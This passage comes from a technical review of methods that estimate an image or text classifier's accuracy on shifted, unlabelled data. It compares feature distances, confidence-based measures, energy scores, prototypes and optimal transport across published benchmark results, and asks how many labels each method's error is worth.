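For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used 30 histogram bins, 10 clusters and 100 extreme examples, or 140 numbers per feature. Their classifier, a ResNet-44, has 64 features, so the regressor received 8,960 numbers for each dataset. They fitted it on 800 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. They did the same with MNIST and used 700 sample sets for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

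They also collected 25 new natural test sets. Twenty contain Flickr photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one set for each year from 2001 to 2020. The other five contain digits cropped from Shutterstock images. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

| Test sets | FD only | FD, mean and variance | Confidence (AC or DoC) | New description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (1 natural) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
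| Altered CIFAR-10.1 (30 synthetic) | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| Flickr (20 natural) | 7.66 | 7.63 | 7.41 | 7.02 |
| SVHN (1 natural) | 0.85 | 2.09 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Altered SVHN (30 synthetic) | 3.30 | 3.04 | 1.90 | 1.87 |
| Shutterstock digits (5 natural) | 11.91 | 11.79 | 11.04 | 9.52 |
| Altered TinyImageNet (75 synthetic) | 8.13 | 7.96 | 6.26 | 5.95 |

The new description gave the lowest error in every row, but its advantage over plain confidence was usually small, such as 0.4 points on the Flickr sets. Regressors given the mean and variance as well as FD were barely better than those given FD alone. The large advantage that Deng and Zheng's network had on their five test sets therefore did not appear on the 25 new ones.

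The error depended much more on the kind of test set than on the description. With the new description, it was 1.28 points on synthetic versions of CIFAR-10.1 and 7.02 points on Flickr photographs. Sun and colleagues used different alterations for the synthetic test sets and the fitting sets, but they suspect that the sets still resembled each other.

### Counting prototypes

*A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) adapts word counts to images. The method clusters the source features and uses the cluster centres, called prototypes, in place of words. It assigns each target image to the nearest prototype and records the share of images that each prototype receives. These shares can be fed to a regressor or compared with the source shares using the JS divergence.

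This can detect differences that FD misses. In the earlier example with an FD of zero, the source is a bell curve and the target has half its values at −1 and half at 1. Dividing the source into three clusters gives prototypes at about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, which receive 27%, 46% and 27% of the source. The same prototypes receive 50%, 0% and 50% of the target, so the JS divergence is about 0.19.

The method has the opposite weakness for large shifts. Whether the target is a bell curve centred on 10 or on 20, nearly every value goes to the prototype at 1.22. The JS divergence is therefore the same for both, much as PAD stops changing once it reaches its maximum.

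Tu and colleagues fitted a small network to the prototype shares of CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage at five levels of severity. They tested it on two natural sets, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, and on 50 synthetic versions of CIFAR-10.2 with ten new kinds of damage. On those 50 versions, the RMSE was 4.55 points with 80 prototypes and 3.68 with 100, compared with 5.60 for Deng and Zheng's inputs and 5.75 for a regression on DoC. With 80 prototypes, the error rose from 2.5 points for the mildest damage to 6.5 for the most severe.

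On the two natural sets, the errors were only 0.22 and 0.12 points with 80 prototypes, compared with 0.49 and 0.26 for DoC. These sets are a much easier test than Flickr photographs because their creators tried to reproduce the way CIFAR-10 was made. CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, so chance alone can move the measured accuracy by almost a point, and differences of a few tenths are weak evidence about which method is better.

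Tu and colleagues also used the prototypes to choose training data, which would help a hospital with several labelled archives decide which one to train on. They trained networks on 36 datasets, 30 of them altered versions of the other six, and tested each network on six kinds of image, such as sketches and paintings. The JS divergence between a training set and the target had an average Pearson correlation of −0.96 with accuracy, compared with −0.90 for FD and −0.82 for MMD.

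### Meta-distribution energy

Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, proposed a measure that uses only the classifier's outputs on the target. Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit for class $k$. The energy of an input is

$$Z(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is low when at least one logit is large. In one example, they added increasing amounts of fog to CIFAR-10 images. Average energy rose as accuracy fell. They then combined the energies of all $N$ target images into the meta-distribution energy (MDE):

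$$\mathrm{MDE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{Z(x_n)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{Z(x_i)}}.$$

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to understand:

$$\mathrm{MDE} = \log N + \Big[\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{Z(x_i)}\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} Z(x_i)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is zero when all the energies are equal and positive otherwise, so MDE measures how much the energies vary, regardless of their overall level. Two images have an MDE of 0.69 if their energies are both −10 or both −5, and 2.02 if their energies are −10 and −6. However, the motivating observation about fog concerned the average energy, and changing every energy by the same amount changes the average but not MDE.

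Because of the $\log N$ term, MDE also depends on the number of images. A set of 10,000 images has an MDE about 1.6 higher than a set of 2,000 with the same distribution of energies. Keeping the set sizes equal or subtracting $\log N$ avoids this difference.

Peng and colleagues fitted a line to predict accuracy from MDE on synthetic datasets and tested it on natural ones. The table gives the average MAE in percentage points. In MNLI, a text task, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

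| Source | Natural test sets | FD | AC | Average energy | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 8.47 | 8.61 | 2.88 | 1.78 |
| TinyImageNet | 7 | 11.05 | 10.90 | 3.23 | 2.15 |
| MNLI | 5 | 16.98 | 16.08 | 7.23 | 5.76 |

These are large improvements over FD and AC. However, the baselines did much worse than in earlier papers, as the errors on CIFAR-10.1 show:

| Measure | Sun and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
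|---|---|---|---|
| FD only | 0.96 | – | 5.55 |
| Confidence (AC or DoC) | 0.84 | 0.49 | 9.61 |
| The paper's own method | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

For a single classifier, AC and DoC differ only by a constant and a change of sign, so lines fitted to them give identical predictions. Tu and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used CIFAR-10-C for their synthetic data, yet the errors they reported for confidence differ by a factor of almost 20. They used different networks, and Peng and colleagues averaged over three of them, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so details of the implementation probably matter too. On CIFAR-10.1, MDE's error was about the same as the error Sun and colleagues reported for confidence, so MDE's advantage over the older measures remains uncertain.

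Peng and colleagues also give a theorem linking MDE to the classifier's loss, but the formula contains the true label, so the theorem does not show that unlabelled data determine accuracy. A more practical argument for MDE is that it needs no source data once the line has been fitted. This is only a small advantage over FD, which needs just the source mean and covariance, both easy to store.

One of their tests examined changes in class frequencies, which Deng and Zheng's sample sets leave out. They removed images from synthetic test sets to make the class sizes unequal. MDE remained accurate while the smallest class had at least 40% as many images as the largest, but its error rose sharply at 20% or less. Medical data, such as Zech and colleagues' X-rays, can be far more unbalanced than this.

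### Data in tables

Companies also run classifiers on tables, such as customer records, where the usual alterations for images make no sense. In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019) instead asked an expert to specify the likely shifts. For example, an expert who knows that branches sometimes enter incomes in thousands could write a program that divides some incomes by 1,000. The researchers tested the idea on logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network.

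*Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (2020) developed the method further. BBVA's *PerformancePredictor*, a program based on that paper, follows three steps:

1. Apply the specified errors to labelled data that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each altered dataset, record the classifier's performance and the percentiles of its outputs.
3. Fit a regressor that predicts performance from the percentiles.

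The confidence percentiles contain more information than average confidence (AC). AC is 75% both when a classifier is 75% confident about every customer and when it is 100% confident about half of them and 50% confident about the rest, but the percentiles differ between the two cases. The method doesn't need the classifier's features, so it works even when the classifier runs on another company's servers and returns only its outputs.

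Using the classifier's outputs also avoids some problems with checking its inputs directly. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues point out in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems* that an input check can raise a false alarm when a column the classifier ignores changes. It can also miss a small change that makes the classifier fail, such as replacing letters with digits to get an offensive word past a filter.

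The 2020 paper reports reliable predictions in most cases and better results than several baselines, even when the data contained errors that nobody had specified. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) tested regressors on ten tabular datasets and found that those based on shift-detection measures, including distances, did not generalise from synthetic alterations to new domains. Error predictors, which estimate where the classifier is likely to be wrong, did consistently better.

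A regressor is useful when engineers know which errors are possible but not which one has occurred or how severe it is. If they know exactly which error has occurred, they can measure its effect directly, as Leest and colleagues did.

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, and its score depends on the boxes' positions as well as their labels. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and averages the results over ten overlap thresholds. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* that a distance between features cannot capture these spatial relationships.

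Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes, keep the most confident and discard the rest. PCR, a method by Yoo and colleagues, computes two scores from the discarded boxes. The consistency score is high when the detector proposes many boxes in the same place but has little confidence in them, which usually means there is no object there. The reliability score is high when many confident proposals surround the boxes the detector keeps. A linear regression then predicts mAP from the two scores.

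For vehicles, Yoo and colleagues used ten labelled image collections. They fitted the regression on altered versions of nine collections, predicted mAP on the unaltered tenth, and repeated this with each collection held out in turn. They did the same for pedestrians, using nine collections in total. Deng and Zheng generated all their sample sets from a single seed set, whereas Yoo and colleagues' fitting data include natural differences between collections as well as synthetic alterations. However, this design requires several labelled collections.

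The table gives the average RMSE in points of mAP for four detectors and two ways of altering the images. Box stability measures how much the boxes change when the program randomly switches off some of the detector's features.

| Measure | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| AC | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| ATC | 9.17 | 6.62 |
| Box stability | 6.94 | 6.22 |
| PCR | 4.61 | 3.57 |

PCR was clearly the best of these measures, but an error of 4.61 points is large when mAP on the altered images ranged only from about 0 to 40. Yoo and colleagues did not test FD, so their results don't show whether a feature distance would have done worse.

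Yoo and colleagues also compared two sets of alterations for fitting. An earlier meta-dataset used strong changes in colour, brightness and rotation. They considered these unrealistic and replaced them with ten kinds of damage, such as noise, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. The new meta-dataset covered a wider range of mAP, but it made PCR's predictions worse for all four detectors on both tasks. The average error rose from 3.54 to 5.69 points for vehicles and from 2.89 to 4.26 for pedestrians.

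This is most likely because many of the new fitting sets were much harder than the test sets, which contained unaltered images. A straight line may fit ordinary images badly if it also has to fit images on which the detector finds almost nothing. When Yoo and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each level of severity, the error was larger at higher levels. Covering a wide range of accuracies can therefore make predictions worse if the target lies in only a small part of that range.

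## Do predictors fitted on synthetic shifts work on natural ones?

Regressors fitted on altered images usually predict accuracy better on other altered images than on photographs from a new source. With the best dataset description of Sun and colleagues, for example, the error was 1.3 points on altered versions of CIFAR-10.1 but 7.0 points on Flickr photographs. The measures may contain little information about natural shifts, in which case only a different measure will help. It is also possible that the measures are informative but accuracy falls at a different rate on natural shifts, making a line fitted to synthetic ones wrong. Fitting the line on natural shifts should then help.

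Guillory and colleagues tested this most directly. They fitted regressions on one group of shifts and tested them on others, using several distances and confidence measures.

### Twelve networks and three groups of shifts

All twelve networks were classifiers of ImageNet photographs: AlexNet (an early design), VGG-19, five ResNets of different depths, two variants of ResNet, and three networks whose training included altered images to make them more robust. Each network had a regression fitted only to its own drops in accuracy.

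The synthetic shifts came from ImageNet-C, a standard collection of ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of alteration at five intensities. Guillory and colleagues divided them into two groups:

- **Group 1** has three kinds of noise, four weather effects (frost, fog, snow and brightness), and four digital effects (JPEG compression, pixelation, changed contrast and elastic distortion).
- **Group 2** has five kinds of blur, speckle noise, spatter and changed colour saturation.

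The split was meant to keep similar alterations in the same group, so that a regressor would never be tested on a shift that closely resembled one it was fitted on. But speckle noise is in group 2 and the other three kinds of noise are in group 1, so the errors on held-out alterations may be slightly too low.

The natural group has six datasets. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, an attempt to repeat the way ImageNet was collected. ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch of sketches, and ImageNet-Rendition of artworks, cartoons, toys and similar depictions. A seventh dataset, ImageNet-A, consists of natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Guillory and colleagues tested on it separately and never used it for fitting.

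### Errors after fitting on altered images

The table gives the MAE in percentage points, averaged over the twelve networks, after fitting on group 1. Three of the measures are new. The domain classifier scores how likely an image is to be from the target, and its AUC is the probability that a random target image scores higher than a random source image. Rotation prediction trains a linear model on the network's features to predict which of four rotations was applied to an image, and the measure is that model's accuracy on the target. The difference of entropies (DoE) is like DoC but uses entropy instead of confidence. Entropy is high when a classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The last three rows need no fitting.

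| Measure | Altered images (group 2) | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| Domain classifier's AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| FD | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD (linear) | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| DoE | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| DoC, no fitting | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Assume no drop | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |

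On altered images, FD predicted accuracy as well as DoC, and PAD and MMD were only slightly worse. Tests on altered images alone would therefore have given no reason to prefer a confidence-based method to a distance-based one.

DoC's error was about 1 point higher on natural shifts than on synthetic ones, while FD's was three times as large and PAD's more than six times. PAD did worse than assuming no drop in accuracy. FD and MMD still halved the error of that assumption, but they did no better than AC, which needs neither source images nor shifts to fit on. (The paper gives AC's error on natural shifts as 8.7 points in one place and 9.2 in another, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

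Fitting on group 2 instead of group 1 led to the same conclusion, with errors on natural shifts of 6.6 points for DoC, 11.1 for MMD, 12.6 for FD and 26.1 for PAD.

The 72 predictions for each measure come from testing twelve networks on the same six datasets, three of which are versions of ImageNet-V2, so they are weaker evidence than 72 independent predictions would be. The differences of 1 or 2 points between FD, MMD and AC could easily change with another choice of datasets. DoC's advantage is more secure, because it reduced AC's error by close to half on all six datasets.

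Prediction error also varied widely across the natural datasets. AC was within 5 points on the video frames and on one version of ImageNet-V2, but much further off on the sketches and renditions. Even DoC had a larger error on sketches and renditions than AC had on the photographic datasets. An average error of 5 points therefore understates the likely error on a target that looks very different from the source.

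DoC did not always improve on AC for altered images either. Its predictions were worse for Gaussian blur and defocus blur, two of the eight alterations in group 2.

### Is the measure at fault, or the line?

Guillory and colleagues tested whether a straight line was the wrong shape by replacing it with a neural network with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The results hardly changed. On natural shifts, still only DoC, with or without fitting, and DoE beat AC. This is not surprising, because the network still receives only one number for each dataset.

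Guillory and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure on natural shifts. The distances may mainly contain information about synthetic shifts, or a relation fitted on synthetic shifts may not hold for natural ones. Their results suggest that the right explanation depends on the distance.

For PAD, the fitted line is clearly a large part of the problem. PAD correlated well with the real drops on natural shifts but predicted them worst, and Guillory and colleagues conclude that its regression overfitted to the synthetic shifts. Suppose, for example, that a domain classifier detects all the synthetic shifts easily, so their PADs lie between 1.6 and 2, and that the drops rise linearly with PAD from 10 to 60 points. The fitted line then has a slope of 125 points per unit of PAD. Now suppose three natural datasets have PADs of 1.2, 1.6 and 2 and drops of 10, 30 and 50 points. The correlation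 between PAD and drop is perfect, but the line predicts drops of −40, 10 and 60 points. It misses by 27 points on average, and for the first dataset it predicts that accuracy will rise by 40 points.

The real regressions also predicted impossible accuracies. PAD's average error on ImageNet-A was 110.9 points, which can happen only if some predictions were below 0% or above 100%. Limiting predictions to between 0% and 100% would be an easy improvement, though it would not make PAD accurate.

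The best evidence on FD comes from a reverse test, in which Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on the six natural datasets and tested them on altered images. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Measure | Altered images (group 1) | Altered images (group 2) |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| FD | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| MMD (linear) | 8.3 | 6.0 |
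| DoE | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| DoC | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| DoC, no fitting | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| AC | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Here FD beat the fitted version of DoC on both groups, with less than half of DoC's error on group 2. A line fitted to the natural datasets therefore passes fairly close to the altered ones. If FD contained no information about natural shifts, that line would be arbitrary and would be very unlikely to fit 19 kinds of alteration this well.

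FD transfers well from natural to synthetic shifts but badly in the other direction, possibly because the natural datasets cover a wider range, from near copies of ImageNet to sketches. Suppose two synthetically altered datasets have FDs of 10 and 12 and accuracy drops of 30 and 36 points, while two natural ones have FDs of 2 and 20 and drops of 10 and 50 points. The line through the natural datasets predicts the altered ones' drops with an average error of 3 points, because their FDs lie between 2 and 20. The line through the altered datasets misses the natural ones' drops by 7 points on average, because it has to extend far beyond FDs of 10 to 12. If this is what happened, fitting on shifts with a wider range of distances might improve FD's predictions. Alternatively, the natural datasets may be scattered more widely around any line, which no choice of fitting shifts could correct.

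DoC did poorly in the reverse test because it was fitted on natural shifts. Without any fitting, it had errors of 5.8 and 4.3 points, about the same as FD. Fitting probably made it worse because confidence falls too little on natural shifts. A line fitted to them therefore predicts a larger drop in accuracy for each point of lost confidence, which is too pessimistic for altered images. So FD won partly because the regression made DoC less accurate.

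This also helps explain why DoC transfers better in the more useful direction, from synthetic to natural shifts. Confidence and accuracy have the same unit, so a 10-point drop in confidence suggests a drop of about 10 points in accuracy even without a regression. The regression only has to adjust that estimate. FD and PAD have no such starting point, so their slopes come entirely from the shifts used for fitting and can be completely wrong for a different kind of shift.

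Guillory and colleagues did not fit FD on some of their natural datasets and test it on the others, though this test would matter most for choosing between the two explanations. Elsahar and Gallé ran such a test on product reviews and found that distances worked well, but their domains were much more alike than photographs and sketches are.

### Photographs chosen because they are hard

No method predicted accuracy well on ImageNet-A. The networks lost 87 points of accuracy on average, and even DoC, fitted on altered images, mispredicted the drop by 38.8 points. All the distances predicted it less accurately than AC.

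Distances are badly suited to this dataset because its creators chose unaltered photographs that the classifier got wrong, not photographs that look unusual. These images may not be far from ordinary ones in the network's features. A line fitted to synthetic shifts, where large accuracy drops come with heavy noise or thick fog, may then predict a much smaller drop than the real one.

Fitting on the six natural datasets reduced DoC's error on ImageNet-A from 38.8 to 29.2 points and DoE's from 52.4 to 37.1. PAD improved the most, from 110.9 to 73.4, but was still far worse than AC. FD's error fell only from 71.3 to 69.1, so fitting on synthetic shifts does not fully explain its failure on this kind of shift.

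Few users will encounter data collected to fool their classifier, but a hospital could face a milder version of the problem if it runs the classifier only on scans its doctors find difficult. Those scans might come from the usual scanner and look much like the rest, yet be much harder to classify.

### Networks trained on altered images

The regression assumes that a network responds similarly to synthetic and natural shifts, but training on altered images can make this assumption false. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for networks trained with two methods that alter the training images, AugMix and DeepAugment.

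| Network | Natural shifts | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 37 |
| AugMix | 23 | 29 |
| DeepAugment | 21.7 | 26 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 20 | 20 |

The network trained with both methods lost 17 fewer points of accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 on altered images, but only 5 fewer on natural shifts. A line fitted to its losses on altered images is therefore likely to underestimate its losses on natural shifts.

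The results fit this account. DoC improved on AC for every network except the one trained with both methods, and improved on it much less for the AugMix network. Guillory and colleagues suggest another contributing cause. They measured how far each shift was from ordinary ImageNet images, but these networks had also trained on altered images, so the measured difference may not reflect how far the target was from their training data.

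Developers often alter training images to make classifiers more robust. A developer who trains a classifier on changes of brightness and contrast, then fits the regressor on the same changes, will probably underestimate the effect of a new scanner on accuracy. Fitting the regressor on alterations that were not used to train the classifier would be safer.

### Evidence from other datasets

Later studies often leave out the feature distances. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten predictors on 29 shifted datasets but did not include FD, MMD or PAD. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* also omits them from its comparison. Li and colleagues object that distance methods need access to source data for every new estimate, an additional regression model, or both.

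*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) did include FD. It reports R², the share of the variance in accuracy that a straight line accounts for, averaged over three networks. Office-31 and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects in different styles or settings, and the tumour slides in Camelyon17 come from different hospitals. The last column gives the number of points behind each R² for the natural shifts. These numbers were worked out from the paper's rank correlations, which can take only certain values with so few points.

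| Shift | FD | AC | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 0.87 | 0.92 | |
| Altered CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.94 | |
| Altered ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.98 | |
| Office-31 (natural) | 0.07 | 0.49 | 6 |
| Office-Home (natural) | 0.60 | 0.77 | 12 |
| Camelyon17 (natural) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 3 |

FD predicted accuracy consistently well on altered images, but on natural shifts it ranged from useless to almost perfect. Both extremes are weak evidence. The almost perfect result, on Camelyon17, comes from only three points. With so few points, two unrelated, normally distributed variables have an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. For Office-31 and Office-Home, Xie and colleagues trained a separate network on each domain, so a single line has to fit several networks with different feature scales. FD could therefore predict each network's accuracy well and still have a low R².

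These figures also don't show whether a line fitted to altered images would work on natural ones, because each R², like a correlation, measures how closely the test datasets follow their own best-fitting line.

*Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* fitted regressors on synthetic changes to tabular data and tested them on new domains. Those based on shift-detection measures failed, while error predictors did better. The paper attributes this failure to the shift measures being "not expressive enough", which fits the earlier point that the size of a change in the inputs poorly predicts the harm it does. For images, Khramtsova et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Gradient Information for Out-of-Domain Performance Estimations*, report more broadly that the accuracy of linear predictors depends strongly on the shift, whether their input comes from the network's features or from its performance.

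A distance can even be smaller for a new hospital's images than for the source's own test images. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined networks that classify skin lesions, with the ISIC collection as the source and PAD-UFES as the target. It used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each image's features lie from the source average, relative to the source's spread. The median squared distance was lower for the target than for the source test images in all 13 trained networks. In one group of networks, it was 8.6 for the target and 13.5 for the source test images. A rule that treats distant images as risky would have rated the target as safer than the source.

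FD would not fail in exactly this way, because it compares two distributions instead of measuring how far individual images lie from the source mean. Suppose the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 1 to 0.25, but FD rises from 0 to 0.25. FD therefore detects the difference, but it cannot distinguish a target whose images are all close to the source mean from one with more unusual images.

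### A case where distance did better

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result to Guillory and colleagues. The study fitted regressors on synthetic data and applied them to models that were not used to develop the method. For five image classifiers, Deng and Zheng's distance method had an average error of 11.8 points, compared with 16.6 for DoC and 17.5 for ATC. The order was the same for five language models that turn questions into database queries, with errors of 12.0, 15.9 and 17.7 points.

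The fitting data may be part of the reason. Pham and colleagues used an image generator to change the lighting, object materials, camera angle, background, or context (including weather and motion blur) in photographs. A second program then removed images that no longer seemed to match their labels. Most of these changes resemble the differences seen in photographs from a new place, so a line fitted to them might carry over better to natural shifts. The study did not repeat the experiment with ordinary alterations, which would have tested this explanation.

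The comparison averages each method's error over many pairs of source and target, so it doesn't show how the methods did on natural shifts alone. DoC's error in this comparison is more than three times the 5.0 points that Guillory and colleagues obtained on natural shifts, and the difference could come from harder targets or a different implementation. The image results also contain a mistake, since the average printed for another baseline is higher than all five numbers it summarises.

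Pham and colleagues had much better results with their own method, MetaEvaluator, which had an average error of 3.8 points on images. Its regressor is fitted on many models at once. It takes as input three distances (FD, a Mahalanobis distance and a version of the Wasserstein distance) and a short list of numbers that describes the model being evaluated. For a new model, a few steps of training on labelled synthetic datasets adjust only this list. Averaging the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled datasets gave an error of about 10 points, so most of the improvement came from the learned function. If the result holds up on natural shifts, it would suggest that distances contain useful information that a single straight line does not capture.

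Whether a shift is natural or synthetic is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. Yu and colleagues tested how well ten predictors rank models, which is a different task from estimating accuracy. They counted a predictor as effective if its Spearman correlation was above 0.7. Nine were effective on altered CIFAR-10 images and nine on NICO++, a natural collection in which the backgrounds of objects change, but only four were effective on altered ImageNet images. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because the images change while the relation between image and label stays mostly the same. NICO++ therefore has much covariate shift and little concept shift, the condition that methods without labels need.

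### How many labels is a prediction worth?

The alternative to predicting accuracy is to label some target examples and measure it. A simple way to judge whether an error of 5 or 11 points is good is therefore to work out how many labels would give the same error.

Suppose a user labels $n$ random target examples and the classifier's true accuracy on the target is $p$. The measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected error is

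$$e \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a true accuracy of 60%, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, and solving for $n$ gives $n \approx 0.153/e^2$. The table applies this formula to the errors that Guillory and colleagues found on natural shifts after fitting on group 1.

| Method | MAE on natural shifts | Labels with the same expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 23.4 | 3 |
| FD | 11.3 | 12 |
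| MMD (linear) | 10.4 | 14 |
| AC | 8.7 | 20 |
| DoC, no fitting | 7.2 | 29 |
| DoC | 5.0 | 61 |

On these figures, a regression on FD estimates accuracy about as well as 12 labelled images would. On altered images, where its error was 3.8 points, matching it would have taken more than 100. More recent methods have errors in the same range as those of DoC and AC. One, proposed in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compares the classifier's answers with those of a large general-purpose model. Its average error over a mixture of natural and synthetic shifts was 6.5 points, about what 36 labelled images would give.

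The calculation assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of the target and that the labels are correct. If a hospital labels only its first 61 scans and they all come from one ward, the estimate may be far off for the rest. The number of labels needed also depends on the true accuracy. At 90%, about 23 labels would match an error of 5 points, because measured accuracy varies less when nearly all the answers are right. The table uses average errors over twelve networks and six datasets, so a regression could match far more labels than this on an easy target and far fewer on a hard one.

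Labels also let the user reliably estimate how uncertain the measured accuracy is. With 61 labels and a true accuracy of 60%, a 95% confidence interval is wide, extending about 12 points in either direction. With a regression fitted on altered images, the user gets no comparable warning when the target is unlike the shifts used for fitting. More unlabelled images make the measured distance more precise but don't correct the error in the regression line. More labels always reduce the expected error, although halving it takes four times as many.

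The two approaches can also be combined by averaging their estimates. If DoC and a sample of 61 labels each have an average error of 5 points, and their errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the combined estimate has an expected error of about 3.5 points. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the predictions from confidence were nearly always too optimistic on natural shifts.

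Prediction without labels is most useful when even a few dozen labels are too expensive or too slow to get, for example if each one requires a biopsy. For a single hospital with a radiologist available, labelling 61 X-rays is probably less work than building a meta-dataset. But such a small sample can only estimate overall accuracy. If 1% of the X-rays show pneumonia, as in the Indiana data, there is a 54% chance that none of the 61 do, in which case the hospital would learn nothing about how often the classifier misses the disease. A regression that predicts only accuracy would not provide this information either.

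## Can other ways of measuring distance do better?

FD and MMD reduce a dataset to one distance, and a classifier's accuracy can differ greatly between datasets at almost the same distance. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from a ResNet-50 tested on altered CIFAR-10 images. The model was 61% accurate on a dataset with an FD of 223.36, but only 47% accurate on one with an FD of 224.04. In another comparison, MMD rose from 87.63 to 88.35 while accuracy fell from 67% to 48%.

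Some researchers have therefore changed what the distance measures. One method compares the classifier's outputs with the class frequencies of the source set. Another measures how far each target example lies from the training data and uses that distance to correct the classifier's confidence. Two others use quantities closer to the classifier's decisions. One measures how far apart the predicted classes lie, and the other measures how far a network's weights move when researchers retrain it on those predictions.

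### Matching outputs to class frequencies

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, add a piece of information that average confidence (AC) does not use, the share of each class in the source set. Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), is a Wasserstein distance between the classifier's outputs on the target and the source labels. It works as follows:

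1. Run the classifier on $n$ target images and keep all the class probabilities for each image.
2. Take $n$ labels in the same proportions as in the source set, and give one to each image. Giving class $k$ to image $x$ costs $1 - p_k(x)$.
3. Find the assignment with the lowest total cost. The average cost per image is the predicted error rate.

Suppose half the source images are cats and half are dogs, and the classifier labels all four target images "cat". Two of those four must still receive the label "dog".

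| Image | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Assigned label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | cat | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | dog | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | dog | 0.6 |

The average cost is 0.4, so COT predicts 60% accuracy, while AC predicts 80%. If two of the images really are dogs, the true accuracy is 50%.

AC is the same calculation without the restriction on class frequencies, so each image receives its most probable label. COT therefore never predicts a higher accuracy than AC. Let $\delta$ be the smallest share of the classifier's answers that would have to change for its predicted class frequencies to be right. The true error is at least $\delta$, and Lu and colleagues also prove that COT predicts an error of at least $\delta/2$ if the target has the same class frequencies as the source. AC has no such limit. In the example, where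 $\delta$ is 0.5, if the classifier were 100% sure that all four images were cats, AC would predict 100% accuracy and COT would predict 50%.

COT and AC give the same estimate when the predicted class frequencies match those of the source, however overconfident the classifier is. This happens, for example, when the classifier mistakes as many cats for dogs as dogs for cats.

A variant, COTT, replaces the average cost with a threshold. Lu and colleagues match outputs to labels on source data and choose the threshold so that the share of costs above it equals the known error rate. The predicted target error is the share of target costs above the same threshold. The table gives some of their MAEs in percentage points. In Nonliving-26, the target data contain unfamiliar varieties of the source classes. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches, and CivilComments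 contains online comments.

| Target | DoC | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Altered ImageNet | 9.3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties | 30.5 | 19.9 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| RxRx1 | 8.4 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| CivilComments | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

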